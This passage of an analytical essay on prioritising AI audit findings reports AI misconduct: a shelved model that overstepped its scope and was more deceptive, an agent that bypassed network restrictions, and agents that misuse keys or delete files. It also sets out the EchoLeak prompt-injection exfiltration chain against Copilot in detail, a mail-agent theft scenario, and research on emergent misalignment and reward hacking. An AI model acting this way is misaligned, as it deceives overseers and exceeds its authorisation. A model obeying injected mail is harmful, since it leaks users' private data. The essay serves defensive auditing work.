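Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail and files, had a real flaw that worked in much the same way. The catalogue lists it as CVE-2025-32711, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions, and writes confidential data into a web address in its answer. The employee's program then contacts that address automatically, which sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

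Several safeguards had to fail in turn. A classifier that detects injected instructions missed the email, and a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed the link. A rule limiting which websites the program may contact should have blocked the request, but the attackers could route it through a permitted Microsoft service. If only the classifier and the link filter had failed, the attack would have required the employee to click the link. The severity of each weakness therefore depended on which others were present.

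Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June. It said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The catalogue has one entry for the whole chain, which Microsoft scored 9.3 and NVD scored 7.5. CVSS could rate the chain once someone had assembled it, but nobody could have known from the scores to look for it.

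Microsoft had already fixed a similar chain in July 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes that flaw, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link that the victim had to click. Within six months of the fix, Aim Security had a chain that didn't need the click. Both attacks depended on Copilot reading a stranger's email together with the user's private data, which suggests that fixing individual attack paths didn't remove the underlying problem. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal content, though they accept that this makes the assistant less useful because it may ignore relevant mail.

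### Permissions that should not meet in one agent

Some developers have turned this lesson into a design rule. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can use the other two to steal the data. Removing any one of the three breaks the chain, so the rule provides a cut for a whole family of attack graphs.

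Meta published its own version, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments without sending information out.

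A developer can apply the rule before anyone has found a flaw and without estimating probabilities. But the rule is blunt, because many useful agents, including the mail agent, need all three properties to do their jobs. Two properties can also be enough for serious harm, since an agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete files could do damage without access to private data. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approves hundreds of routine actions a day.

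An auditor could record the combination as a separate system finding so that it can be ranked. The mail agent's owner would then have a seventh finding, which needs no success rate and belongs near the top of the list. The record limit described above would be a partial fix, because the agent would still handle private data, but only that of the customer it was answering.

### Tracing effects across components

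Chains can also cause harm without an attacker. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The model then writes a crisis response, and a moment of stress ends up as a formal workplace report, even though each component may have done roughly what its maker intended.

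Neumann and Singh argue that current audits would struggle with such a case. An audit of the model alone doesn't cover the database or the classifier. An audit of the finished application may reveal the unwanted report but not which component caused it. Different companies often control the components, so perhaps nobody can see the whole sequence. Neumann and Singh want auditors to follow data through the system and record how each component changes it.

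The example is hypothetical, and the paper proposes research directions rather than a finished method. But its point about access matters for ranking, because auditors need the configuration of the surrounding software as well as the model to rank chains. An auditor who had only the mail agent's model could measure how often it obeys hidden instructions, but couldn't find out which records the agent can open or where it can write, and so would miss the most useful repair in the graph.

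### Combined deficiencies in financial audits

Financial auditors already have a formal rule for combining minor problems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, sets out the rule in AS 2201, its standard for auditing the internal controls behind a company's accounts. The standard defines a material weakness as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. An auditor who finds even one material weakness must give an adverse opinion on the controls.

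Suppose one employee can both add a supplier and approve payments to it, and the person who should check the bank statements often skips a month. Either fault alone might be tolerable, but together they could let the employee pay a fake supplier for a long time without anyone noticing.

Under the standard, auditors group deficiencies that affect the same account or disclosure, the same claim about it, or the same component of internal control. They then judge each group, so they don't have to try every combination. An AI safety auditor could group findings by what they put at risk. F2, F3 and F4 all affect customer records, so the auditor would consider them together and judge F5, the jailbreak that produces insults, separately.

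AS 2201 also makes severity depend on whether a misstatement could reasonably happen, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for one. The auditor must still consider compensating controls, which are other checks that would catch the error, but only if they are precise enough to catch a material one. An AI auditor could likewise count the record limit in the mail agent's favour after confirming that it works.

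The comparison has limits. AI audits have no equivalent of the recognised materiality threshold for financial accounts, though applying that threshold takes judgement. A group of deficiencies also doesn't have to form a sequence. Two weak controls over the same account can each let errors through separately, so fixing one doesn't make the other less dangerous, whereas removing any single step breaks a chain.

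### Too many paths

The number of combinations grows quickly. Forty findings contain 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and 91,390 groups of four, ignoring the order of the steps. Jha and colleagues extended their small example by two machines, four actions and some extra vulnerabilities and firewall settings, and the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* puts the limit for drawing a graph by hand at about a hundred nodes.

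This objection is weaker for networks than it seems from the number of combinations. Most combinations don't reach the attacker's goal, and an analyst who works backwards from the goal can ignore them. The analyst also doesn't have to list every path to check a proposed set of fixes. A program can delete the edges that the fixes remove and test whether the attacker can still reach the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

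For AI agents, the harder problem is deciding what the actions are. A step in a network attack requires specific conditions, such as a particular version of a program, while almost any wording might affect a model. As Neumann and Singh point out, agents may also choose their tools as they work, so the connections can change after the audit.

One way around this is to draw the graph from the agent's permissions and assume that an attacker who controls the model can make it do anything those permissions allow. The mail agent has only a few relevant permissions, so its graph fits on a page, while an agent with hundreds of tools would still need software to build its graph. The assumption exaggerates the danger from a model that rarely obeys hidden instructions, but the graph remains valid when the developer updates the model, as long as the permissions stay the same.

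### Chains that exist only on paper

Chains are easier to imagine than to carry out. An auditor can nearly always connect some minor findings to a disaster, and a team that took every such chain seriously would neglect plain flaws that attackers can already use. In Stephens's own AI example, an attacker injects a prompt, abuses an integration with too many permissions and moves through a badly isolated plugin into internal systems, but Stephens doesn't report a case in which this happened.

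Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step of an attack path separately, on a scale that runs from hypothesis, through controlled experiments and observations of real software, to confirmed incident. Under his rule, good evidence for every step doesn't count as evidence for the whole path. If researchers have demonstrated each step in a different laboratory, the path is still a constructed scenario until someone observes it from start to finish. His own scenario is unproven by this standard, and he says he found no public record of the complete attack up to 5 August 2026.

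A ranking could use the same distinction. A chain that testers have run end to end, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak, should be rated by its final harm, even if no criminal has used it. If testers have seen the steps only separately, the chain should get a provisional rating and a test. If any step is pure conjecture, the chain should go on a list to investigate. Stephens also wants proof that a finding is exploitable in the company's own environment, and would move findings that fail this test down the queue.

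Some tests, however, are too dangerous or time-consuming to run. Nobody should destroy a company's backups to prove that an agent can, and a team with only a week for testing will leave many real chains unproven. If a chain could cause severe harm and is easy to fix, for example by removing a permission nobody uses, it makes sense to fix it without waiting for proof.

The mail agent's chain is easy to test. The testers have seen each step happen separately, but they haven't seen a leak. They could add a fictitious customer to the database and send the agent 100 emails, each with a hidden instruction to include that customer's record in the reply. If the agent follows the instruction 4% of the time and leaks the record whenever it does, the chance of seeing at least one leak is about 98%.

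## Ranking by the harm at stake and the decision to be made

An analyst must choose the attacker's goal before drawing an attack graph. In the mail agent's graph, the goal was to steal customer records, and a different goal could have put different findings at the top. Ranking by harm starts with that choice. The team lists the worst outcomes it finds credible, works out which findings make each outcome more likely, and decides what to do about each finding.

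The method ends in an action because a score alone doesn't determine what to do. An engineer who reads that F2, the hidden instruction, has a CVSS score of 8.2 still doesn't know whether to work on it tonight or next month. A company can set a cut-off, such as fixing everything above 7 first, but then the decision depends on a number that nobody has compared with the harm. The right action also depends on who is choosing, since a model's developer can delay a release, while a customer may only be able to remove a permission.

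### How SSVC works

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the CVSS score with a decision tree. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, and in 2020 they developed a version for the US government and critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) presented the original trees as a hypothesis that avoided some of CVSS's problems, and invited others to test it.

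In the guide to its own version, CISA (2022) asks analysts to judge five things:

| Decision point | What the analyst judges | Values, mildest first |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether anyone has used the flaw in an attack or published a way to | None, Public PoC (proof of concept), Active |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker can reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them | No, Yes |
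| Technical impact | How much control or information the attacker gets | Partial, Total |
| Mission prevalence | How far essential functions depend on the affected component | Minimal, Support, Essential |
| Public well-being | What a successful attack would do to people | Minimal, Material, Irreversible |

The analyst combines the last two answers into one value. The value is High if the component directly provides an essential function or if the harm would be irreversible, for example when several deaths are likely. It is Low if both answers are Minimal, and Medium otherwise.

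The tree then leads to one of four decisions. Track means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and Track* adds closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than normal. Act means also involving the organisation's leaders and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

Suppose researchers have published working attack code for a flaw in the software that controls a city's water pumps, but there is no evidence that anyone has used it. Exploitation is then Public PoC. A script can find and attack the pumps over the internet (Automatable: Yes), and the attacker gets complete control (Technical impact: Total). Supplying water is an essential function, so the merged value is High and the decision is Attend. Once there is reliable evidence of an attack, the decision becomes Act. If the same flaw were in a program for booking the city's tennis courts, its CVSS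 Base score could be identical, but the merged value would be Low and the decision would be Track, even with the attack code in circulation.

SSVC also handles attacks that work only some of the time better than CVSS does. CISA counts a small chance of total control as Partial impact, but only if the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. F2's 4% rate wouldn't count as Partial, because an attacker can easily send more emails. Analysts can also consider chains of flaws. If one flaw requires an account, but a second unpatched flaw easily gives attackers one, the analyst can answer Yes to Automatable.

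However, only four of the 36 possible combinations of answers lead to Act, the tree's highest priority, and all four require active exploitation. A flaw that could kill many people can't rank above Attend until someone exploits it. This is a reasonable way for an agency to ration emergency work across thousands of flaws, but it doesn't suit a developer deciding whether to release a model that outsiders haven't yet attacked. The developer would need a different first question, such as whether testers have produced the harm from start to finish.

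### Paying for demonstrated impact

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have practical reasons to reward demonstrated harm. A company that paid the same for every flaw would receive many trivial reports. When payment depends on impact, the reporter, who already knows the technique, has to prove the harm. That proof shortens arguments about severity, since a company can hardly dispute a copy of a test customer's private record. Paying for impact also encourages reporters to look for flaws they can chain together. Stephens obtained cloud credentials, which he could show as proof, by combining three minor bugs that would have earned him little separately.

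A reporter who has found a way into a live system may go further than is safe because doing so earns a larger reward. Programmes can limit this risk by accepting demonstrations on test accounts as proof.

0DIN's jailbreak score only partly follows this principle. It counts the quality of the output but gives more weight to how many models a technique works on. A programme that set payments by this score alone would therefore pay more for a technique that gets mild content out of every model than for one that gets expert attack code out of the most capable model.

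### From a harm scenario to a finding

AI developers already work backwards from harm when they plan their safety tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), they typically start with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and can use historical precedents such as the NotPetya malware of 2017. They then write a scenario that specifies the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques, the stages of the attack and the damage. In that scenario they look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers. A model that helps with a bottleneck could make the whole attack possible for many more people, while one that helps only with a step that was already easy changes little.

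The same approach can rank findings. Suppose the mail agent's owner most fears that a thief will steal the customer records this year. The probabilities below are invented, except the second, which follows from F2's measured rate.

| Step | Safeguard | Finding that bears on it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief targets the agent | None | None | 20% |
| The agent obeys at least one of 50 hidden instructions | The model's training | F2 | 87% |
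| The agent opens other customers' records and sends them out | Limits on records and addresses, not yet in place | F3, F4 | 80% |
| Nobody notices in time | Monitoring | None | 50% |

If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, multiplying them gives a 7.0% chance of the theft. The value of a repair is then:

value = (P − P′) × H

P is the probability of the harm now, P′ is the probability after the repair, and H is the size of the harm. Retraining the model until F2's rate falls from 4% to 0.4% would lower the chance of theft from 7.0% to about 1.5%. Limiting the agent to the record of the customer it is answering would lower the chance of theft to about 0.2%, if mistakes in the limit left a 2% chance at the third step.

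These values change as the company makes repairs. Retraining is worth about 5.5 percentage points if done first, but only about 0.14 points once the record limit is in place. A team should therefore recalculate the values after each major repair instead of ranking its findings once and working down the list.

The table also averages over thieves with different levels of skill. Suppose half of them are skilled and would succeed at the last three steps with probabilities of 99%, 95% and 90%, while the other half would succeed with probabilities of 75%, 65% and 10%. The averages are still 87%, 80% and 50%, but the chance of theft is now about 9%, because the thieves who are good at one step are good at the others too.

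*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for such problems. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from uncertain facts to the facts they influence. Each fact has a table that gives its probability under every combination of the facts that influence it. The thief's skill would be one fact, with arrows to the three later steps. When testers learn something new, they update the relevant part and software recalculates the rest. The paper applies the method to phishing, where AI affects the content and targeting of messages, the attackers' infrastructure and the volume of attacks, and also helps defenders.

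Jackson and colleagues don't propose a single threshold, and their examples suggest that any estimate could quickly go out of date. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI for 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Anyone who still assumed such attacks needed a skilled team would have underestimated their probability.

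### How much risk is too much

A probability leads to a decision only if someone has said how much risk is acceptable. Developers can do this directly by setting a risk threshold, a likelihood or severity of harm they won't accept, but the Frontier Model Forum considers such thresholds hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Most developers use capability thresholds instead. For example, OpenAI's High level for cyber risk covers a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Meta, by contrast, defines its thresholds by outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network.

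Both kinds of threshold can turn a finding into an action, since a model that crosses one needs more safeguards. But many thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement to apply them.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored twelve developers' published safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every developer scored below 25% on stating a maximum risk in terms of both probability and severity. The policies often used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole was 17%, and a developer that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored only 39%.

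These scores measure written commitments, and a developer may do more in private than it promises. The gap still matters for ranking because two developers with the same finding could make opposite decisions without either breaking its own policy, and outsiders would have no stated limit to compare the decisions with. Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, so standards could weaken across the industry.

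### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also mentioned how the model reported its work to users.

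Other outlets relayed further details from The Wall Street Journal's report. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did worse on two safety evaluations, which The Wall Street Journal didn't name. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

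Both faults are behavioural findings that involve no attacker or jailbreak, so CVSS and CJS would have been little help in ranking them. The harm at stake is easier to see. OpenAI had designed the model to do complex work with less human help. A user who isn't watching depends on the model's own report to learn that it has overstepped, and if the report is inaccurate, the user loses the chance to undo the damage.

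The alternative to releasing the model also mattered. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, which it had described as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Customers could keep using Astra, which reduced the downside of waiting. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained its decision in these terms, and it was under other pressures. It had just paused some work on its most capable models after an agent bypassed its network restrictions.

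OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), excerpted in thezvi's newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also rated the model at its Critical level for cyber capability and released it with stronger safeguards.

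So OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with a reporting fault soon after a reporting fault had helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1. The two decisions may be consistent, because leaving out an obstacle can do less harm than misreporting an action, and OpenAI did not say that GPT-6.2 shared GPT-6.1's trouble with scope. But none of these accounts gives GPT-6.1's failure rate or the pass mark it missed, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-6.2 had improved enough or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

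### The mail agent's findings by harm and action

In CISA's tree, F2 rates Public PoC for exploitation because prompt injection is a well-known method. Automatable is Yes because a script can send the emails, and Technical Impact is Total because the thief could get every record. If answering mail only supports the company's essential work, the merged value is Medium and the decision is Track*. If answering mail is itself essential, the decision is Attend.

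Under Track*, the company could wait for its normal update cycle. It should still limit access to records now, because an engineer can probably do that in an afternoon. CISA tells analysts to record how hard a repair is, but that difficulty doesn't change the decision. A company that builds its own decision tree could add the difficulty of the repair as a branch.

The table below ranks the findings for the company that runs the agent. It assumes that the system prompt contains no secrets.

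| Finding | Worst credible outcome | What the company should do | What the model's developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2, obeys a hidden instruction | A thief takes the customer records | Limit records and addresses now | Reduce the rate in the next version |
| F4, writes to outside addresses unasked | Private data reaches a stranger without any attack | Limit addresses now | Reduce the rate in the next version |
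| F3, looks up records it doesn't need | Another customer's data gets into a reply | Nothing beyond the record limit | Reduce the rate in the next version |
| F6, produces expert attack code | A criminal uses the code against other organisations | Tell the developer and block senders who keep trying | Check at once whether other tools can write the same code |
| F5, produces insults | An embarrassing exchange becomes public | Wait for the next update | Fix it if the fix doesn't block legitimate requests |
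| F1, reveals its system prompt | None | Nothing | Nothing |

F6 comes first for the model's developer because it has the largest possible harm of the six findings and could affect every product that uses the model. The developer doesn't yet know whether the code gives criminals anything new, so the first step is to test that. If no other tool can write the code, the developer should strengthen the safeguard before releasing the model more widely.

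### When an extreme scenario outranks everything

Multiplying harm by probability can give absurd results when the harm is enormous. Suppose an auditor imagines a catastrophe that would kill a million people and guesses that F1 raises its probability by one in a million. The expected loss is one life, which ranks F1, a finding about a harmless system prompt, above the theft of customer records. If the auditor had guessed one in a billion, the expected loss would have been a thousandth of a life, and no test could show which guess was closer.

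SSVC avoids this by using broad categories. Once several deaths are likely, a higher death toll doesn't change the value, and even a High value leads only to Track if there is no known exploit, the attack isn't automatable and the impact is Partial. But a flaw that could kill three people gets the same value as one that could kill three million, which is hard to accept for the most capable AI models. Developers worry about those models because the harm could be so large.

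A developer could instead keep a short list of catastrophic scenarios, each with its steps and safeguards, and ask whether a finding weakens one of those safeguards. F1 would drop out immediately. F6 would stay in if the scenario required attack code that criminals can't get elsewhere. This replaces a guess about a tiny probability with a claim that testers can check, though it still requires judgement.

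### Guesswork and unknown deployments

The 20% chance that a thief targets the mail agent is a guess, but the ranking is still useful because the order of the repairs doesn't depend on that figure. The record limit prevents more thefts than retraining whether the chance is 2% or 60%. Retraining would be the better repair only if a thief who controls the agent could still get the records more than about 17% of the time despite the limit, which the company can test.

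Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem either. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a developer that states no acceptable level of risk still accepts one through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders find that choice harder to examine. The objection has more force when a team compares different kinds of harm. Nobody can say with confidence whether F2's threat to one company's customers is worse than F6's threat to strangers. If the next step for each finding takes little effort, the team can do both and postpone the comparison until it has better evidence.

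Findings are harder to rank when the deployment is unknown. An auditor who tests a model before release can measure how often it obeys hidden instructions, but can't know what customers will connect it to. CISA's guide doesn't include "unknown" as an answer, so its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence, but new kinds of AI agent have little history.

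The auditor can leave that part of the tree for the customer to complete. For F2, the auditor might tell the customer to limit the agent's permissions before launch if it can open private data or take consequential actions, and otherwise to fix the problem in the normal cycle. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, from the Carnegie Mellon team that maintains the method, requires every question and outcome to be explainable to a non-expert, which matters if customers answer the questions themselves. CERT/CC also lets teams with the same answers choose different actions, because some accept more risk than others.

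This works when the harm falls on the customer, who then has a reason to answer carefully, but it works badly for F6, where the victims are other organisations and the customer loses little by choosing the mildest answer. The developer should make that decision before release, assuming that at least one of its thousands of customers will give an attacker enough access to use the jailbreak.

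## Do minor behavioural faults in models combine as software flaws do?

The mail agent's attack graph shows which permissions to remove, but it doesn't give the probability of a theft. It also doesn't help a developer who has a long list of a new model's bad habits and doesn't know what customers will connect the model to. To rank that list, the developer needs to know whether habits combine as software flaws do. Habits can combine this way, but the links between them are looser, and two habits may share a cause even if neither leads to the other.

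### Multiplying the rates

An exploit for a software flaw usually works every time on a machine with the right version and settings, so an attacker who has built a chain of exploits can keep using it. A model shows a behavioural fault only some of the time, so an attacker may lead it through three unwanted steps on one attempt and fail at the first step on the next.

The theft from the mail agent has three such steps. The agent follows a hidden instruction (F2, 4%), looks up customer records it doesn't need (F3, 10%) and writes to an outside address (F4, 20%). If the steps are independent, the chance that one hostile mail causes a leak is 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. A thief who sends 1,000 such mails then has about a 55% chance of at least one leak.

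However, the 10% and 20% rates come from runs with no attacker, and an attacker's instruction asks for both actions. If a hijacked agent looks up the records 60% of the time and, once it has them, sends them out 70% of the time, the chance per mail is 0.04 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.0168, which is 21 times as high as with the earlier rates.

| Out of 1,000 hostile mails | If the three rates are independent | If a hijacked agent usually continues |
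|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys the hidden instruction | 40 | 40 |
| It then looks up the records | 4 | 24 |
| It then sends them to an outside address | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| Chance of at least one leak | 55% | over 99.99% |
| Mails needed for an even chance of a leak | 867 | 41 |

The 60% and 70% are invented, but nothing in the testers' record rules them out. The record shows only that the chance of a leak is at most 4% per mail, because the agent has to obey the instruction first. To narrow this down, auditors need conditional rates, which measure how often each step happens given that the earlier ones have happened:

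P(leak) = P(obeys) × P(looks up | obeys) × P(sends | obeys and looks up)

Auditors could get these rates by running the whole attack, as suggested earlier, by planting a fictitious customer and sending 100 hostile emails. That test has an 82% chance of producing a leak if the second column of the table is right, but only an 8% chance if the first is, so a clean result would not rule out the smaller risk.

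Testers would need fewer mails if they saved the agent's state at the moment it obeys an instruction and restarted it from there many times. A hundred restarts would produce about 42 leaks at the higher rates. Without restarts, testers would need about 2,500 mails to see the agent obey 100 times. They should save several different states, because one hijacked run may not resemble the next.

Some tests of prompt injection already separate the steps of an attack. *InjecAgent* (2024) first checks whether a hidden instruction makes the agent use a tool that extracts data. If it does, GPT-4 simulates the tool's response, and the test then checks whether the agent sends the data to the attacker. WASP, a test for web-browsing agents, has two success rates. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), one is the share of cases in which the agent turns to the attacker's task at any point, and the other is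 the share in which it completes that task. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the share of diverted agents that complete the attacker's task.

The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four out of five benchmarks rely mainly on yes-or-no checks of whether an attack succeeded. A developer who knows only that an attack failed can't tell whether the agent ignored the instruction or obeyed it but got the email address wrong.

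### Steps that depend on context

Unlike a software step in an attack graph, a model's next step depends on everything in its context, so nobody can list all its preconditions.

The same agent can fail at very different rates in different environments. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested an undefended agent with several models on WASP's simulated websites. Hidden instructions diverted it in 14.6% to 29.2% of attacks on GitLab, a site for programmers, and in 36.1% to 61.1% of attacks on Reddit, a discussion site. The tasks on the two sites differ, so the site itself may not be the reason. Still, an auditor who had tested only on GitLab would have badly underestimated the risk on Reddit. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that agents took more unsanctioned actions when the test environment included a conflict of goals or a threat to the AI.

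A rate of zero can be misleading for the same reason. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on a small set of recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model then gave no malicious or dangerous answers to a standard set of questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were bad.

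This matters for chains because each step changes the context for the next. When the mail agent decides whether to write to an outside address, it may already have read a thief's instruction and a page of customer records, neither of which was in the testers' ordinary runs for F4. The new context could also make the agent more careful, if it recognises the request as a theft. The conditional rate can be higher or lower than the rate for the same behaviour on its own, so testers have to measure it.

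### Agents that assemble the chain themselves

Software flaws combine only when an attacker connects them, but an agent can connect several behavioural faults itself while trying to finish an ordinary task, because it chooses its own next step.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes some agents that, when a task is very difficult, use access keys they shouldn't, change settings they weren't supposed to touch, delete files or cross security boundaries. An auditor might record each as a minor finding, but an agent that can't finish its task may do several in a row, because each one removes an obstacle. The author had seen such behaviour only occasionally and relied partly on other people's reports. The OpenAI agent that bypassed its network restrictions in 2026 may be another case.

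The mail agent could leak data this way too, if it looked up a record it didn't need and then sent it to an outside address unasked. If F3 and F4 are independent, both occur together in 2% of runs, or about 10 times a day at 500 mails a day. But the agent might misbehave only on the hardest fifth of its mail, where it makes needless look-ups half the time and always writes to an outside address unasked. The overall rates would still be 10% and 20%, but both faults would occur together in 10% of runs, or about 50 times a day. If the two faults occurred on different kinds of mail, they would never occur together.

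The company can find out which is true from its existing logs. It can count the runs that contain both faults and check how many of the outgoing mails included data from the needless look-up.

### Many faults from one cause

Software flaws are often independent. Fixing an error in a login page usually doesn't affect an error in the billing system, although a badly written component can put the same flaw in many products. But a model's behaviours all come from the same training, and experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that one change in training can produce many of them at once.

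Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect didn't appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The effect therefore seems to have depended on what the insecure code implied about the assistant writing it.

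Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They asked it 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the models trained on incorrect answers showed such misalignment, and this happened in all eight subjects. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

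Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, and searched for those that had become more active after the bad training. The most influential one was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

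They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such answers, who also have other bad habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models that anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

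The two faults in these experiments, writing insecure code and recommending a bank robbery, come from the same change, so an auditor who finds one has a reason to look for the other. No attack graph would connect them, because a model doesn't need to write insecure code before it can recommend robbing a bank, and fixing the code wouldn't block the recommendation.

The effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only once the bad ones reached about 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. Training on text written by ordinary people rarely produced it. Dubiński and colleagues also found misbehaviour in a control that had first seemed unaffected. GPT-4.1 trained on the "teaching purposes" data misbehaved when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

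### Learning to cheat in training

Those researchers chose bad examples on purpose, which a developer wouldn't do. Reward hacking is a more realistic source of bad behaviour. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and an automatic grader rewards success. A model hacks the reward when it gets a high score through a trick, such as making a program exit before the tests can run.

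In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned this kind of cheating also misbehaved on unrelated tests. It had told the models about possible tricks, either in the prompt or through invented documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from its own production environments, where the tricks worked. Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released its models or training environments.

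In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) attempted an open reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute. They used two public models, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, in two sizes each, and programming problems with three loopholes in the grading. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt but told the model not to use them. In another, they first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents about the loopholes.

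All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most training settings, but only the Olmo models did in the second. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The worst model in the second version had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% over six tests, mostly because it misbehaved 65% of the time in one of them, Frame Colleague. It averaged about 2.4% on the other five. Some of the increase may not have come from cheating, because the same model also became slightly worse in a control run without loopholes. Two other models became worse after reading the documents, before they had any chance to cheat. Anthropic had not observed this.

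Wang and colleagues also found mixed results. Their models learned to cheat on real coding problems without becoming broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Those are the faults one would expect to be closest to cheating. On this evidence, reward hacking often leads to related faults, but whether a model becomes broadly malicious depends on the model and its training.

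In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models learned reward hacking when only 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained it. The behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which strengthened it and spread it beyond the original type of task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour would protect them from emergent misalignment, and found that it didn't.

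### How much do models' faults have in common?

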